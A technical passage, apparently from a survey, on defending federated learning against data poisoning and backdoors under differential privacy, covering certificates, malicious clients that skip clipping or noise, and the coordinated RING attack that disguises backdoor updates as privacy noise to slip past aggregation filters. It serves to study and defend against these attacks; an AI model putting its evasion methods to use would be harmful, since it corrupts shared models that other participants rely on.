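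The condition must hold for every way of splitting $R$ changes into added and removed records, so there are $R+1$ cases to check. Treating them separately gives a tighter result than using one profile that covers them all.

Saxena and colleagues tested this on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They used $z = 3$, batches of 128 and eight passes over the data. Certified accuracy was higher than with Rényi accounting, though it fell as the number of passes grew. They plotted certified accuracy against the number of changed records but did not list the values.

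According to the paper, DP-SGD behaves much like the plain Gaussian mechanism at these noise levels, which allows a rough estimate of the improvement. Under Gaussian differential privacy, each CIFAR-10 record then has a μ of about 0.048, and a group of $R$ records has $R$ times that. For a prediction with shares of 0.97 and 0.03, the certificate holds as long as the group's μ is below 1.88.

| Method | Changed records covered |
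|---|---|
| Xie's formula with δ = $10^{-5}$ (ε ≈ 0.15) | 11 |
| Xie's formula with the best choice of δ | 24 |
| Privacy-profile condition | 39 |

All three rows describe the same training run, so a better mathematical analysis more than triples the certificate without losing accuracy. Even so, 39 records are less than 0.1% of the training set.

### Triggers added after training

To cover unknown triggers as well, Saxena and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the test input and compute a second privacy profile for it. They combine this profile with the one for training and apply the same condition to the result.

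In the Gaussian approximation, the squares of the two values of μ add. A trigger whose length equals the standard deviation of the test noise has μ = 1. For the prediction in the table, this leaves $\sqrt{1.88^2 - 1^2} \approx 1.59$ for the training data, so the certificate covers 33 changed records instead of 39. The certificate holds for every trigger up to that length, provided the noise on the input does not make the model less confident.

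The method also covers an attacker who can change training images only slightly. If the operator adds noise to the images, and the attacker can change each one by at most that noise's standard deviation, $\delta_R(\varepsilon)$ falls to about 38% of its usual value at every ε.

#### Random samples of noisy data

Rose and Oprea assume the same kind of limited attacker but do not use DP-SGD. They draw a small random sample of the training data, add noise to the images and sometimes to the labels, and train an ordinary model. They repeat this thousands of times, then have the models vote on a noisy copy of the test image.

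Their certificate bounds the difference between the noisy inputs that the models receive with and without poisoning. They measure it with f-divergences, a family of measures that average some convex function of the ratio $P/Q$. Suppose the attacker can move each poisoned image by at most $u$ and the test image by at most $v$, and the noise has standard deviation σ. If a sample contains $s$ poisoned images, the divergence for that sample depends only on

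$$\frac{\sqrt{s\,u^2 + v^2}}{\sigma}.$$

The method computes this divergence for each possible $s$ and averages the results according to how likely each $s$ is.

Sampling keeps $s$ small. If 2% of the data are poisoned, a sample of 50 images contains one poisoned image on average, and about 36% of samples contain none. Plain group privacy allows each poisoned record to be anything, so its guarantee does not improve when there is a limit on how much an attacker can change each image.

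The strongest result was for telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, where certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 2% of the training images poisoned (about 260 of 13,000). The earlier method RAB, which adds noise to the whole training set without sampling, certified nothing when more than 0.5% of the images were poisoned. This is expected because 260 changes of length 1 have a combined length of $\sqrt{260}$, or about 16, and noise large enough to hide that would ruin the images.

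The certificate against 260 records assumes a much weaker attacker than the one against 39, so the larger number does not by itself show a stronger defence. The attacker could change each training image and the test image by a distance of at most 1, which is enough to turn one black pixel white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker also could not change labels, so the certificate would not cover Naseri's white-pixel attack, which relabelled the images as zero.

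The benefit of limiting how much the attacker can change each image disappears quickly as the limit grows. In tests on all ten digits without a trigger, a limit of 2 per image gave almost the same certificate as no limit. When the attacker could also change labels, adding noise to the labels helped only on the two-class tasks. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, heavy noise on images and labels extended the certificate to 3.5% of the training data.

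### Bounding the training run without noise

Another way to certify training is to track the model's parameters directly. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), Sosnin, Mueller and colleagues adapt abstract interpretation, a technique for proving that software behaves correctly on every possible input. For each parameter, their method computes a range that contains its value under every allowed attack. If every model within the final ranges gives the same answer for an input, no allowed attack can change that answer.

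Unlike the privacy-based certificates, this needs no noise and applies to one trained model rather than to an average over hundreds of runs.

The ranges keep widening as training continues, so the approach suits short training runs and small models best. In the earlier DP-SGD example, one poisoned record could move the local model by at most 0.002 per step. But after the first step, the parameters are known only to within a range, so the honest gradients that depend on them are uncertain too, and this adds to the error at each later step. Saxena and colleagues similarly criticise earlier certificates that cover triggers, including one that follows training in this way, as limited to simple training procedures or particular kinds of model.

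*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats certification as an exact optimisation problem to remove the slack. It cites a 2025 follow-up by Sosnin's group, *Abstract Gradient Training*, which puts certificates for poisoning, unlearning (removing the influence of particular data) and differential privacy into one framework.

### When a count of records is useful

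A record-level certificate suits an honest organisation that has a few bad records. A hospital might receive some tampered scans from an outside clinic, or an employee might alter a handful of entries. The hospital has no reason to skip the clipping or the noise, so the assumption that it follows the protocol holds. A certificate against 12 or 39 poisoned records would be useful here, as long as the operator has grounds for believing that there are no more than that. The limit applies to all the hospitals together, so ten hospitals with four bad records each would exceed a limit of 39.

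A certificate against a few poisoned records is of little use when an attacker controls the client. In Xie's MNIST experiment, one client held about 1,270 images, so a certificate against 12 poisoned records covers less than 1% of them. Plain group privacy would need an ε of about 0.002 per record and a much smaller δ to cover them all. Such an attacker could probably also ignore the protocol, which would void even the certificate for 12 records.

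### Applying the newer methods to whole clients

The privacy-profile method should also work for user-level training with little change, because that training has the same mathematical form as DP-SGD if each client joins each round independently.

The improvement could matter more for clients than for records, because a user-level ε is usually larger. In the earlier example with 3,000 clients, one client has an ε of about 2.4 and a μ of 0.59. For a prediction with shares of 0.97 and 0.03, Xie's formula does not cover even one malicious client, while the privacy-profile condition would cover three by the Gaussian approximation.

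These are estimates, since Saxena and colleagues tested only centralised training. The closest federated result is from Xie and colleagues, who also derived a certificate for malicious clients from Rényi divergence. They used the simpler (ε, δ) version in their main experiments because the Rényi version gives no direct formula for $K$.

Only part of Rose and Oprea's method would carry over to federated learning. The noise relies on a limit on the size of each change, and there is no such limit when a malicious client can replace its data completely. Random sampling still works, and a federated version already exists. Xie and colleagues describe a 2021 scheme by Cao, Jia and Gong that trains many global models (500, for example) on different subsets of clients and takes a majority vote among them.

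Range-based methods would need more work. Server clipping already limits what malicious clients add directly, but these methods would also have to track every honest client's local training from an uncertain starting point.

For a service as large as Gboard, better accounting would help only slightly. The recent English model has a ρ of 0.215, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.66 if it comes from Gaussian noise alone. The privacy-profile condition would then protect a prediction with shares of 0.97 and 0.03 against two malicious phones instead of none. A realistic attacker might control 1,000.

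## When malicious clients skip the clipping and noise

The record-level certificates by Xie and colleagues hold only if malicious clients follow DP-SGD. When the server clips the updates and adds the noise itself, clients cannot skip either step.

Whether a malicious client can skip the clipping and noise depends on who runs those steps, not on whether the privacy is user-level or record-level. In cpSGD, the guarantee is user-level, but clients do the clipping and add the noise, so a malicious client can skip both. Even when the server adds the noise, clients may do the clipping. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro's *Toward Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), an earlier version of their comparison of the two levels, states that the server clips the updates, but its pseudocode puts the clipping in the function that each participant runs. If an operator copied that pseudocode,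 a malicious client could send an update of any size.

When clients run DP-SGD locally, the server receives only their updates, and the protocol gives it no way to check whether a client clipped each gradient or added noise. An update without noise may look unusual, but attackers may imitate the noise to avoid standing out.

### What the attacker gains and what honest clients keep

Honest clients' records stay private because each honest client's guarantee comes from its own clipping and noise. This guarantee holds for any starting model, even one an attacker has manipulated.

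The one-step version of DP-SGD is a partial exception, because its ε depends on the noise from all $m$ clients in a round. If three of 30 clients add none, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum falls by about 5%. A malicious client that does add noise knows what it added and can subtract it from the sum, so a careful analysis would include only the honest clients' noise in any case.

A malicious client that skips the clipping removes the limit on its own influence. In the earlier example of 100 local steps with $C = 1$, a batch of 50 and a learning rate of 0.1, a client that follows the protocol can send an update of length 10 at most, before noise. Averaged over 30 clients, that update moves the global model by at most 0.33, so the attacker needs at least 18 participations to reach a backdoored model at distance 6. A client that skips the clipping can send an update of length 180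 and reach the same model in one round. The honest clients' noise still enters the average, but with $z = 1$ its standard deviation along the attacker's direction is only about 0.004.

### Runs in which only honest clients add noise

Naseri and colleagues tested attackers who skip the clipping and noise, using the white-pixel backdoor on EMNIST with 100 clients who all took part in every round. The table gives the results for 30 attackers.

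| Honest clients | Attackers | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No privacy | 97% | 96% |
| DP-SGD | DP-SGD | 35% | 70% |
| DP-SGD | No privacy | almost 100% | 76% |

With ten attackers, using DP-SGD only on the honest clients made the backdoor more effective, raising its success rate from 67% without a defence to almost 100%. With 30 attackers, the undefended attack already worked nearly every time, so its success rate had little room to rise.

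Naseri and colleagues argue that DP-SGD restricts the models a client can reach in local training, so a client that skips it has more freedom to affect the global model. This explains why skipping DP-SGD works better than following it, but not why the attack did better than in the undefended runs, where the attackers had the same freedom. The two sets of runs differed only in whether the honest clients used DP-SGD.

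A better explanation is that DP-SGD weakens the honest clients' updates but leaves the attackers' at full strength. Suppose clipping and noise reduce the useful part of each honest update to a fifth. Ten attackers among 100 clients then have 36% of the total influence on the model instead of 10%. The noise may also interfere more with learning ordinary digits than with learning the white pixel. Naseri and colleagues did not test honest clients that clip without adding noise, a comparison that would help separate these two effects.

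The drop in accuracy from 96% to 76% also comes mainly from the honest clients' clipping and noise. When the attackers used DP-SGD too, accuracy was lower, at 70%. One likely reason accuracy is higher when they skip it is that only 70 of the 100 clients add noise, which makes the noise in the average about 16% smaller.

Naseri and colleagues acknowledge that record-level training resists backdoors only if the attacker cannot change the algorithm on the device. The low attack success in their main comparison depends on that condition.

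### Attacks on overall accuracy

Wang and colleagues studied attackers who want to ruin the model's overall performance. These attackers can send any values that fit the protocol's format, which for Naseri's DP-SGD algorithm means any numbers. In the simplest attack, malicious clients train to increase the error. One version of this attack clips the gradients and adds noise, and the other skips both.

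In the main tests, two of 20 clients were malicious, the clients held similar data, and the server took a plain average. The table gives the error rates for Naseri's algorithm. All the tasks have ten classes, so guessing gives an error of about 90%.

| Dataset | No attack | Attackers clip and add noise | Attackers skip both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 22.4% | 55.9% | 55.4% |
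| CIFAR-10, small network | 48.6% | 74.2% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 36.8% | 60.6% | 90.0% |

Skipping the protections made a large difference only for the larger network. Attackers who kept them still did severe damage, because DP-SGD puts no separate limit on the whole update. (The pseudocode also lets attackers train for a different number of passes, so their updates may have been longer than a fully compliant client's.)

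A second attack, a form of model replacement, reduced accuracy to roughly chance in every test of this algorithm. Wang and colleagues report the same outcome for a version of the attack that supposedly keeps the privacy mechanism. In their pseudocode, however, this version adds noise during local training and then breaks the protocol by multiplying the finished model by ten, the ratio of all clients to malicious ones, and subtracting an estimate of the honest contribution.

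The privacy guarantees in these tests were loose, with a record-level ε of 13 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 85 on CIFAR-10. When Wang and colleagues lowered ε to 0.75, attackers needed only 5% to 10% of the clients for highly effective attacks, even against servers that filtered updates. But skipping the noise can weaken an attack when the server filters updates. On Fashion-MNIST with three malicious clients and the Multi-Krum filter, the error was 22.5% when attackers skipped the noise and 30.6% when they added it.

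The study does not test the same attacks on training without differential privacy, so it cannot show how much of the damage is due to the privacy mechanism. Model replacement would also destroy an ordinary federated model if the server averages updates without limiting their norm.

### Why strict local privacy makes manipulation easier

Stricter privacy should, in general, help attackers when clients add their own noise. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) illustrate why in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, using a survey method called randomised response. Each of $N$ users holds a value of 1 or −1 and reports it correctly with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, which gives a local privacy guarantee of roughly 2ε. At small ε the reports are almost random, so the server must divide their average by ε to estimate the true average.

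That division also magnifies false reports. If $k$ malicious users ignore the randomisation and change their reports from −1 to 1, the estimate moves by

$$\frac{2k}{\varepsilon N}.$$

With 10,000 users, 100 of them malicious, and ε = 0.1, the estimate moves by 0.2. If the malicious users had lied about their values but randomised them properly, it would have moved by 0.02 on average.

Cheu and colleagues prove that manipulation can cause an error of order $k/(\varepsilon N)$ in any protocol where each user sends one message and the guarantee covers the user's whole input, including protocols that estimate an average gradient. When ε is small, a malicious share of order ε is enough to make such an estimate worthless. If the protocol estimates how often users type each of $d$ words, the error also grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

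One of the protocols that Wang and colleagues attacked, LDP-FL, works much like randomised response. Each client randomly rounds every parameter to one of two permitted values, chosen so that the result is correct on average. The permitted values lie further from the centre than the honest parameters do, by a factor of

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

At ε = 0.75, which Wang and colleagues used on MNIST, this factor is 2.8, and at ε = 0.1 it would be 20. An attacker who always picks the more harmful of the two permitted values can push each parameter that many times as far as an honest client at the edge of the range does on average. In the tests, the error rose from 11.3% to 88.3% when attackers picked the values themselves, and to 64.1% when they kept the random rounding. The server could reject any other value, but that would not stop these attackers, because they sent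 only permitted values.

The theorem does not apply directly to DP-SGD updates, because DP-SGD's guarantee covers single records. For the earlier client with 100 records and a group ε of 10, the factor above is 1.0001, so the theorem establishes almost no advantage for an attacker over falsifying its data. The theorem also covers protocols in which each user sends a single message, whereas federated training takes many rounds.

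Plain averaging of DP-SGD updates is more exposed than the theorem requires, because the server accepts vectors of any length. The theorem's main idea becomes relevant once the server tries to limit that length.

### Ways to enforce the limits

#### A second clip at the server

The simplest remedy is for the server to clip each whole update to a length $S$, in addition to any clipping on the client. This restores the limit of $kS/m$ on what $k$ malicious clients can add directly in a round, and it takes little computation if the server can see individual updates.

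The noise that honest clients add makes the server's clipping less effective. In the example of 100 local steps, each client's update contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per parameter, which gives the noise a total length of about 20 in a network with a million parameters. Suppose the useful part of an honest update has length 2. With $S = 3$, the server shrinks the update to 15% of its length, which reduces the useful part to 0.3. An attacker who adds no noise can use the full length of 3 for the backdoor, ten times as much. Raising $S$ to 20 preserves the honest update but lets the attacker send a backdoor of length 20, which is still ten times the length of the useful part.

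More noise per client would increase the attacker's advantage further, much as in the result by Cheu and colleagues. Without client noise, an honest update would have length 2 and a malicious one length 3.

Wang and colleagues did not test limits on update length because they considered them unworkable with local differential privacy. This is true for LDP-FL, where every update is the same distance from the centre. With DP-SGD, a limit would at least have stopped their model-replacement attacks from reaching the target in one round.

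#### Length limits on hidden updates

*ByzSFL* (2025) notes that secure aggregation makes clipping at the server harder. Clients can instead attach a zero-knowledge proof that their hidden update is within the permitted length. The proof reveals nothing else about the update, and the server rejects updates without a valid one.

In *RoFL*'s (2021) measurements, the server needed 19 to 20 seconds per client to check the proofs and combine updates with 262,000 parameters. Each client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times as much as without protection. Limiting the largest change to any single parameter, instead of the update's total length, reduced the upload to 51 MB. Server time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with ten million would take about 12 minutes per client.

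Newer systems shorten such proofs or combine them with other checks. *Armadillo* (2025) merges two of the component proofs into one that is about a third shorter than the two together. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) includes an optional length check alongside proofs that the server has averaged the selected updates correctly.

A length proof restores the same limit as a server clip and has the same weaknesses.

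#### Checking the client's program

A stricter approach is to verify that the client ran DP-SGD. Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation, in which a device proves that it is running an approved program. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs as ways for a party to prove that it ran a computation correctly.

Any of these would restore the assumption behind the record-level certificates and limit attackers to data poisoning, which needs far more malicious clients than model replacement. But an approved program will still train on mislabelled pictures, and a client whose records are all poisoned would have far more poisoned records than the certificates cover. The certificates are useful for honest organisations, which hardly need the check.

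Cryptographic proofs of a whole training run take a lot of resources. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) describes an earlier scheme for proving that a central trainer ran DP-SGD correctly. The scheme needs repeated exchanges and heavy communication because the computation to be proved is so large.

In *OPFL* (2026), the client commits to its data and gradient in advance, and a verifier repeats the computation and checks that its result is close enough to the committed gradient. The basic version covers one training step per round. Training for more steps also requires commitments to the intermediate models.

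With DP-SGD, either kind of check must also cover how the random numbers are generated. Gaussian noise can take any value, so a client that chose its own "noise" could pick values that insert a backdoor. The client and server could generate the random seed together, but if the server learned the seed, it could subtract the noise, and the client would lose its privacy protection against the server.

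#### Secure hardware on the server

The operator can also move the clipping and noise to secure hardware on its own servers, where clients can check which program is running. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes such a system, which can take individual client updates as input and provide a guarantee that fake clients cannot weaken. If clients upload encrypted data instead of updates, as in Google's newer keyboard system, the attacker can also no longer choose its update.

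This approach requires trust in the hardware, and some training methods are harder to secure than others. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) points out that DP-FTRL, the method Gboard uses, must keep a record of its correlated noise between rounds. A malicious server that repeated a round with different clients could use those correlations to work out the noise and recover past updates.

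#### Noise after secure aggregation

When each client adds a share of the total noise under secure aggregation, malicious clients can leave theirs out, and honest clients can compensate by adding more. If a tenth of the clients add nothing, the others need about 5% more noise each, and if half add nothing, about 41% more. *DP-Hype* (2025), a system in which clients vote privately on training settings, proposes this kind of compensation. The extra noise restores privacy but does not limit manipulation. According to the paper, a malicious vote could have an unlimited effect unless the system also checks its inputs.

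Alternatively, the server can add all the noise to the sum after secure aggregation. No client can then avoid the noise, and honest clients send their updates without noise, so the attacker loses its tenfold advantage in the clipping example. But the noise protects against an attacker only if the system also limits the length of each update, because a single update of length 180 would overwhelm noise with a standard deviation of 3.

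Combining server noise with length proofs provides a full user-level guarantee without revealing any individual update to the server. Clients still have to trust the server to add the noise, because the server receives the exact sum first. PRECAD, the two-server system described earlier, requires less trust because each server adds its own noise.

The remaining drawback is that user-level noise lowers accuracy. The loss is small with thousands of phones per round but usually too large to accept with five hospitals. The hospitals could instead limit the length of each update and keep using DP-SGD to protect their patients' privacy, but a malicious hospital would still benefit from the noise in the honest updates.

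## Privacy noise combined with other defences

A length limit treats updates of the same length alike, whatever they do to the model. In robust aggregation, a server with access to individual updates can also compare them and discard, reweight or trim those that look abnormal. Combining this with differential privacy seems natural because the noise should weaken any backdoor that the filter misses.

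In practice, privacy noise and filtering interfere with each other, and how they do so depends on their order. If clients add noise before the server filters their updates, the noise hides the differences that the filter relies on. If the server filters first and then adds noise, the noise has to be scaled to the filter's sensitivity, which can be much larger than that of a plain average.

### How client noise hides an attacker

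Most filters compare updates by distance or angle. Krum rejects updates that are far from the others, and FLAME groups updates by direction and rejects the outliers. This can work without noise, because honest updates are somewhat similar to each other and malicious updates are even more so.

Consider again the client whose update has a useful part of length 2 and DP-SGD noise of length 20, in a model with a million parameters. In that many dimensions, independent noise vectors are almost exactly perpendicular, both to each other and to the useful parts $u$ and $v$ of two updates. By Pythagoras, the distance between the updates is about

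$$\sqrt{\lVert u - v\rVert^2 + 20^2 + 20^2}.$$

After noise is added, two clients' updates are 28.3 apart if they were identical before and 28.6 apart if they pointed in opposite directions. The noise moves the cosine of the angle between them from 1 to 0.01 in the first case and from −1 to −0.01 in the second. The updates a filter receives are therefore all about equally far apart and almost unrelated to one another.

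A test calibrated to this noise could still use these small differences to tell the two cases apart, because chance alone makes such cosines vary by about 0.001. With ten times as much noise, the cosines shrink to 0.0001, well below that variation, and comparing two updates would reveal nothing.

Li and colleagues measured this masking effect in *Your Privacy My Cloak*. Without differential privacy, the distances and angles between two clients' updates clearly differed depending on whether the pair was two attackers, two honest clients or one of each. When everyone ran DP-SGD, all the cosines were close to zero and the distances overlapped.

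An attacker who omits the noise is conspicuous, but some filters favour the attacker's update instead of rejecting it. In the example, a noise-free update is at a distance of about 20 from every honest update, while honest updates are about 28 from each other. If several attackers omit the noise, their updates are also close together. A rule like Krum, which favours updates with near neighbours, would therefore rank the attackers' updates highest.

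### Attackers who add, omit or coordinate the noise

Li and colleagues tested six filters in a system of 120 clients, 20% of them malicious. Each round had 30 clients, including six attackers, and every honest client ran record-level DP-SGD. In the handwritten-digit task, the attackers put a white square on half of their images.

Besides Krum and FLAME, the filters were DeepSight, which compares how the clients' models behave on extra data; MESAS, which combines six statistical measures; FreqFed, which analyses frequency patterns in the updates; and FLShield, in which clients vote on each other's models. The table gives attack success on digits at ε = 1. The figures in brackets are the percentages of malicious and honest updates that each filter kept.

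| Filter | Attackers add the noise | Attackers omit it | Attackers coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSight | 84% (100 / 100) | 13% (4 / 100) | 99% (100 / 100) |
| Krum | 42% (41 / 56) | 100% (98 / 42) | 100% (98 / 42) |
| FLAME | 65% (41 / 56) | 13% (2 / 66) | 100% (94 / 43) |
| MESAS | 71% (90 / 79) | 96% (73 / 97) | 99% (94 / 93) |
| FreqFed | 61% (42 / 56) | 100% (97 / 42) | 100% (89 / 45) |
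| FLShield | 91% (38 / 37) | 48% (37 / 37) | 99% (40 / 38) |

Attackers who added the privacy noise were hard to detect, but the noise weakened their backdoor. Attackers who omitted it had a strong backdoor, which DeepSight and FLAME almost eliminated. Krum and FreqFed kept nearly all the malicious updates while rejecting more than half of the honest ones. FLShield rejected about the same share of malicious and honest updates, and the resulting models were at most 35% accurate, so its attack success rates are weak evidence of how well it defends.

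The coordinated attack, which Li and colleagues call RING, combines the advantages of the other two. Each attacker adds a disturbance that looks like privacy noise by itself, but the attackers choose their disturbances so that they cancel when the server adds up the updates. The backdoor therefore reaches the model at nearly full strength, even though each update the filter checks is noisy. The attackers do not need to know which filter the server uses.

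The coordinated attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average across four datasets and all six filters, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added the noise and 51.9% for those who omitted it. The tests used ε = 5 for the digit and tweet datasets and ε = 20 for the two photograph datasets. Only the coordinated attack was reliable, because each of the two simpler attacks did very well against some filters and failed against others.

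The evidence is strongest on digits, where the models were usually about 90% accurate at ε = 5. The CIFAR-10 models attacked without a filter were only about 27% accurate in one test and 36% in another, and the tweet classifiers, which had two labels, were mostly between 55% and 65% accurate. Li and colleagues don't report how often these weak models give the attacker's answer when they haven't been attacked. On tweets, the simpler attacks already succeeded more than 98% of the time against every filter except FLAME, so coordination could raise that rate only slightly.

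The coordinated updates were not perfectly disguised either. Krum, FLAME and FreqFed kept about twice as large a share of them as of the honest updates. Rejecting the updates most likely to pass these defences may not be a reliable fix, because the pattern changed with how the data were divided. On tweets, FLAME kept a larger share of coordinated than honest updates under one division, but filtered out the coordinated ones under another.

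#### Noise level and number of attackers

The coordinated attack needs honest clients to add enough noise to conceal the malicious updates, and enough attackers to share the work of concealing them. The table shows the attack's success on digits when one setting changes at a time. The standard setting is ε = 5, a record-level threshold of $C = 10$ and six attackers per round.

| Setting | DeepSight | Krum | FLAME | MESAS | FreqFed | FLShield |
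|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ε = 10 | 100% | 14% | 11% | 99% | 11% | 100% |
| $C = 1$ | 86% | 19% | 17% | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Two attackers | 90% | 94% | 83% | 4% | 100% | 91% |

At ε = 10, honest clients add less noise, and three of the filters caught almost all the malicious updates. Looser privacy can therefore make a system safer against this attack if it uses the right filter. Under stricter privacy, the attack still worked at ε = 1. At ε = 0.5, the digit models under this attack were at most 22% accurate, which is too low for them to be of much use.

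Lowering $C$ had a similar effect to raising ε. As with user-level clipping, a loose threshold adds noise without adding signal, and here the extra noise helps hide the attack. The lower threshold also reduced accuracy somewhat. Without a filter, the model under coordinated attack was 82% accurate at $C = 1$ and 92% at $C = 10$.

With two attackers, the disturbances can cancel only if they are exact opposites, which is an unusual pattern. MESAS kept 5% of these updates. With four attackers, the attack's success rate against MESAS rose from 4% to 93%.

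The attackers must also take part in the same round. When the server chose clients at random and 5% were malicious, two or more attackers were selected together in only half of the rounds, and the attack's success rate on digits ranged from 21% to 72%, depending on the filter. The rate rose to between 81% and 98% with 10% malicious clients, and to above 99% against every filter tested with 20%.

These shares are far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. If 0.01% of phones were malicious and 1,000 phones took part per round, two malicious phones would take part in the same round about once every 200 rounds. A malicious hospital could not use the attack unless it controlled a second participant. The attack is most plausible in a medium-sized system where an attacker can register several clients.

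#### Countermeasures

Dropping a random share of the updates disrupts the cancellation, but Li and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy more than it reduced attack success. They also considered a strict deadline for updates, since attackers need time to coordinate, but this would exclude honest clients with slow devices or connections.

The server can also add its own noise, which the attackers cannot cancel. In a test on digits, increasing the server's noise cut attack success from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy fell from 88% to 11%, about the level of guessing. Honest updates in this test contained both client and server noise, while the attackers' updates contained only server noise.

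Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a system in which the server adds noise instead of the clients. If the server provides user-level privacy and clients add no noise, attackers have no client noise to imitate. When clients add noise for a user-level guarantee, as in cpSGD, the noise could also mask attacks, but Li and colleagues leave that to future work. Their results are therefore evidence against relying on filters when clients run DP-SGD, but not against user-level training with a trusted server.

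#### Using the noise as a test

Noise with a known distribution can also help a filter detect malicious updates. Heavy noise gives an honest update a predictable length and spread, so an update without them is suspect. *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (Xiang, 2023) uses DP-SGD noise this way to reject malicious updates, and reports good accuracy with up to 90% of clients malicious.

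No rule can protect against every attack by a malicious majority without further information, because a majority that behaves consistently looks like the honest group. The 90% figure must therefore depend on the kinds of attack or on additional assumptions. The coordinated attackers above are hard for such a test to detect because they imitate the noise. Li and colleagues did not include this defence among their six.

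### Why the conflict grows with the model

The experiments above test particular filters against particular attacks. Theorists have separately studied how well any method could do against untargeted attackers, usually called Byzantine, who may send anything and want to stop the model from learning.

*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gave the first theoretical analysis of combining the two. Its privacy guarantee is record-level and covers a single training step. The clients do not trust the server with private data, so each adds noise to its gradient before sending it.

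The standard proofs that a filter works require honest gradients to agree well enough. Let $V$ be the variance of the honest gradients before noise, $s$ the standard deviation of the noise in each of $d$ parameters, and $g$ the true gradient. The proofs need

$$\frac{\sqrt{V + d\,s^2}}{\lVert g \rVert} \le \kappa,$$

where the limit κ depends on the filter and falls as the share of malicious clients rises. The noise contributes $s\sqrt{d}$ to the numerator, so a larger model breaks the condition sooner. Larger batches help because $s$ is inversely proportional to the batch size $b$. To keep the same guarantee, $b$ must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

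For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues estimate that the batch must exceed 5,000 records. The estimate omits constants that make the condition stricter. The most tolerant filter they considered averages the group of gradients that lie closest together. With this filter, at ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$ per step, their formula shows that a batch of 5,000 can satisfy the condition only if at most 3.5% of clients are malicious, and a batch of 50 only if at most 0.04% are.

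Guerraoui and colleagues also tested a phishing-website classifier with only 69 parameters, trained by 11 clients, five of them malicious. With batches of 50, training worked under either the noise or the attack alone, but did noticeably worse under both. Batches of 500 removed this drop, while with batches of 10 the noise alone was harmful. The researchers describe the conflict as hard to resolve in practice, but not strictly impossible.

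### The three-way trade-off with accuracy

The condition in the 2021 proofs is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter can work even when the condition is not met. In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) did without this condition and found the smallest error that any method can achieve. As before, clients protect individual records from a curious server, but the guarantee now covers the whole training run.

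Suppose all $N$ clients take part in every round, $k$ of them are malicious, and each holds $L$ records. Let $G$ measure how much the honest clients' data differ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at least

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 N L^2} \;+\; \frac{k}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 L^2} \;+\; \frac{k}{N}\,G^2.$$

The term with $d$ comes from privacy alone, the term with $G$ comes from attackers alone, and the middle term is added when both are present. Attackers can do damage even without noise because the server cannot distinguish a malicious client from an honest one with unusual data.

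That additional penalty is $k/d$ times the penalty from privacy alone. With ten malicious clients ($k = 10$) and a million parameters ($d = 10^6$), it is a hundred-thousandth of the privacy penalty, so the conflict can be very small. The privacy penalty still grows with the size of the model.

This error requires an unusual filter. The server measures how widely each possible group of $N-k$ updates spreads in its most variable direction, then averages the group with the smallest spread. With 30 clients and six attackers, there are 593,775 groups to check. For rules that need less computation, such as the median, Allouah and colleagues proved only a weaker result, in which the middle term is $d$ times larger. The additional error would then be $k$ times the error from privacy alone, instead of a negligible fraction of it.

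The matching method achieves the error for strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point. The losses of ordinary neural networks are not strongly convex. The proof of the lower bound on the error also assumes very strict privacy, with ε below about 0.007 for 100 clients with 1,000 records each, although Allouah and colleagues say a slightly looser bound would not need this assumption.

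In work from 2022, privacy and robustness help each other in a setting where the server is trusted and only the released model has to be private.

### Filtering before adding the noise

If clients trust the server, they can send updates without noise, and the server can filter them and add noise to the result. This removes the masking effect, but the amount of noise depends on how much one user's data or one record can change the filter's output.

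A private median can need far more noise than a private average, even when nobody is attacking. *DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2023) illustrates this with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If one number can change by up to 1, the average changes by at most 0.2, but the median can change by 1. With more numbers, the average becomes less sensitive, while the worst case for the median stays the same.

#### Record-level privacy with client momentum

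DP-BREM avoids the median. Each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, called momentum, and the server works as follows:

1. It takes the difference between each client's momentum and the previous global momentum.
2. It clips each difference to a length $S$.
3. It adds the clipped differences, adds noise scaled to the effect of one record, and updates the global momentum and the model.

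The running average makes a small malicious push easier to distinguish from the random variation in an honest client's gradients, because that variation partly cancels over time while a push in the same direction every round does not.

The privacy unit is one record, and the basic version relies on a trusted server. One threshold limits each record and another limits each client, as in PRECAD, the same researchers' earlier system.

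The table shows how the error bound depends on where the noise is added. $V$ is the variation among honest updates, $W$ is the noise level, including its growth with $\sqrt{d}$, and $k$ is the number of malicious clients. The example uses $V = 1$, $W = 10$ and $k = 10$, and the bounds leave out constants.

| Noise | Error bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | $V\sqrt{1+k}$ | 3.3 |
| Each client adds it before momentum and clipping | $(V+W)\sqrt{1+k}$ | 36 |
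| The server adds it after clipping (DP-BREM) | $V\sqrt{1+k+W}$ | 4.6 |

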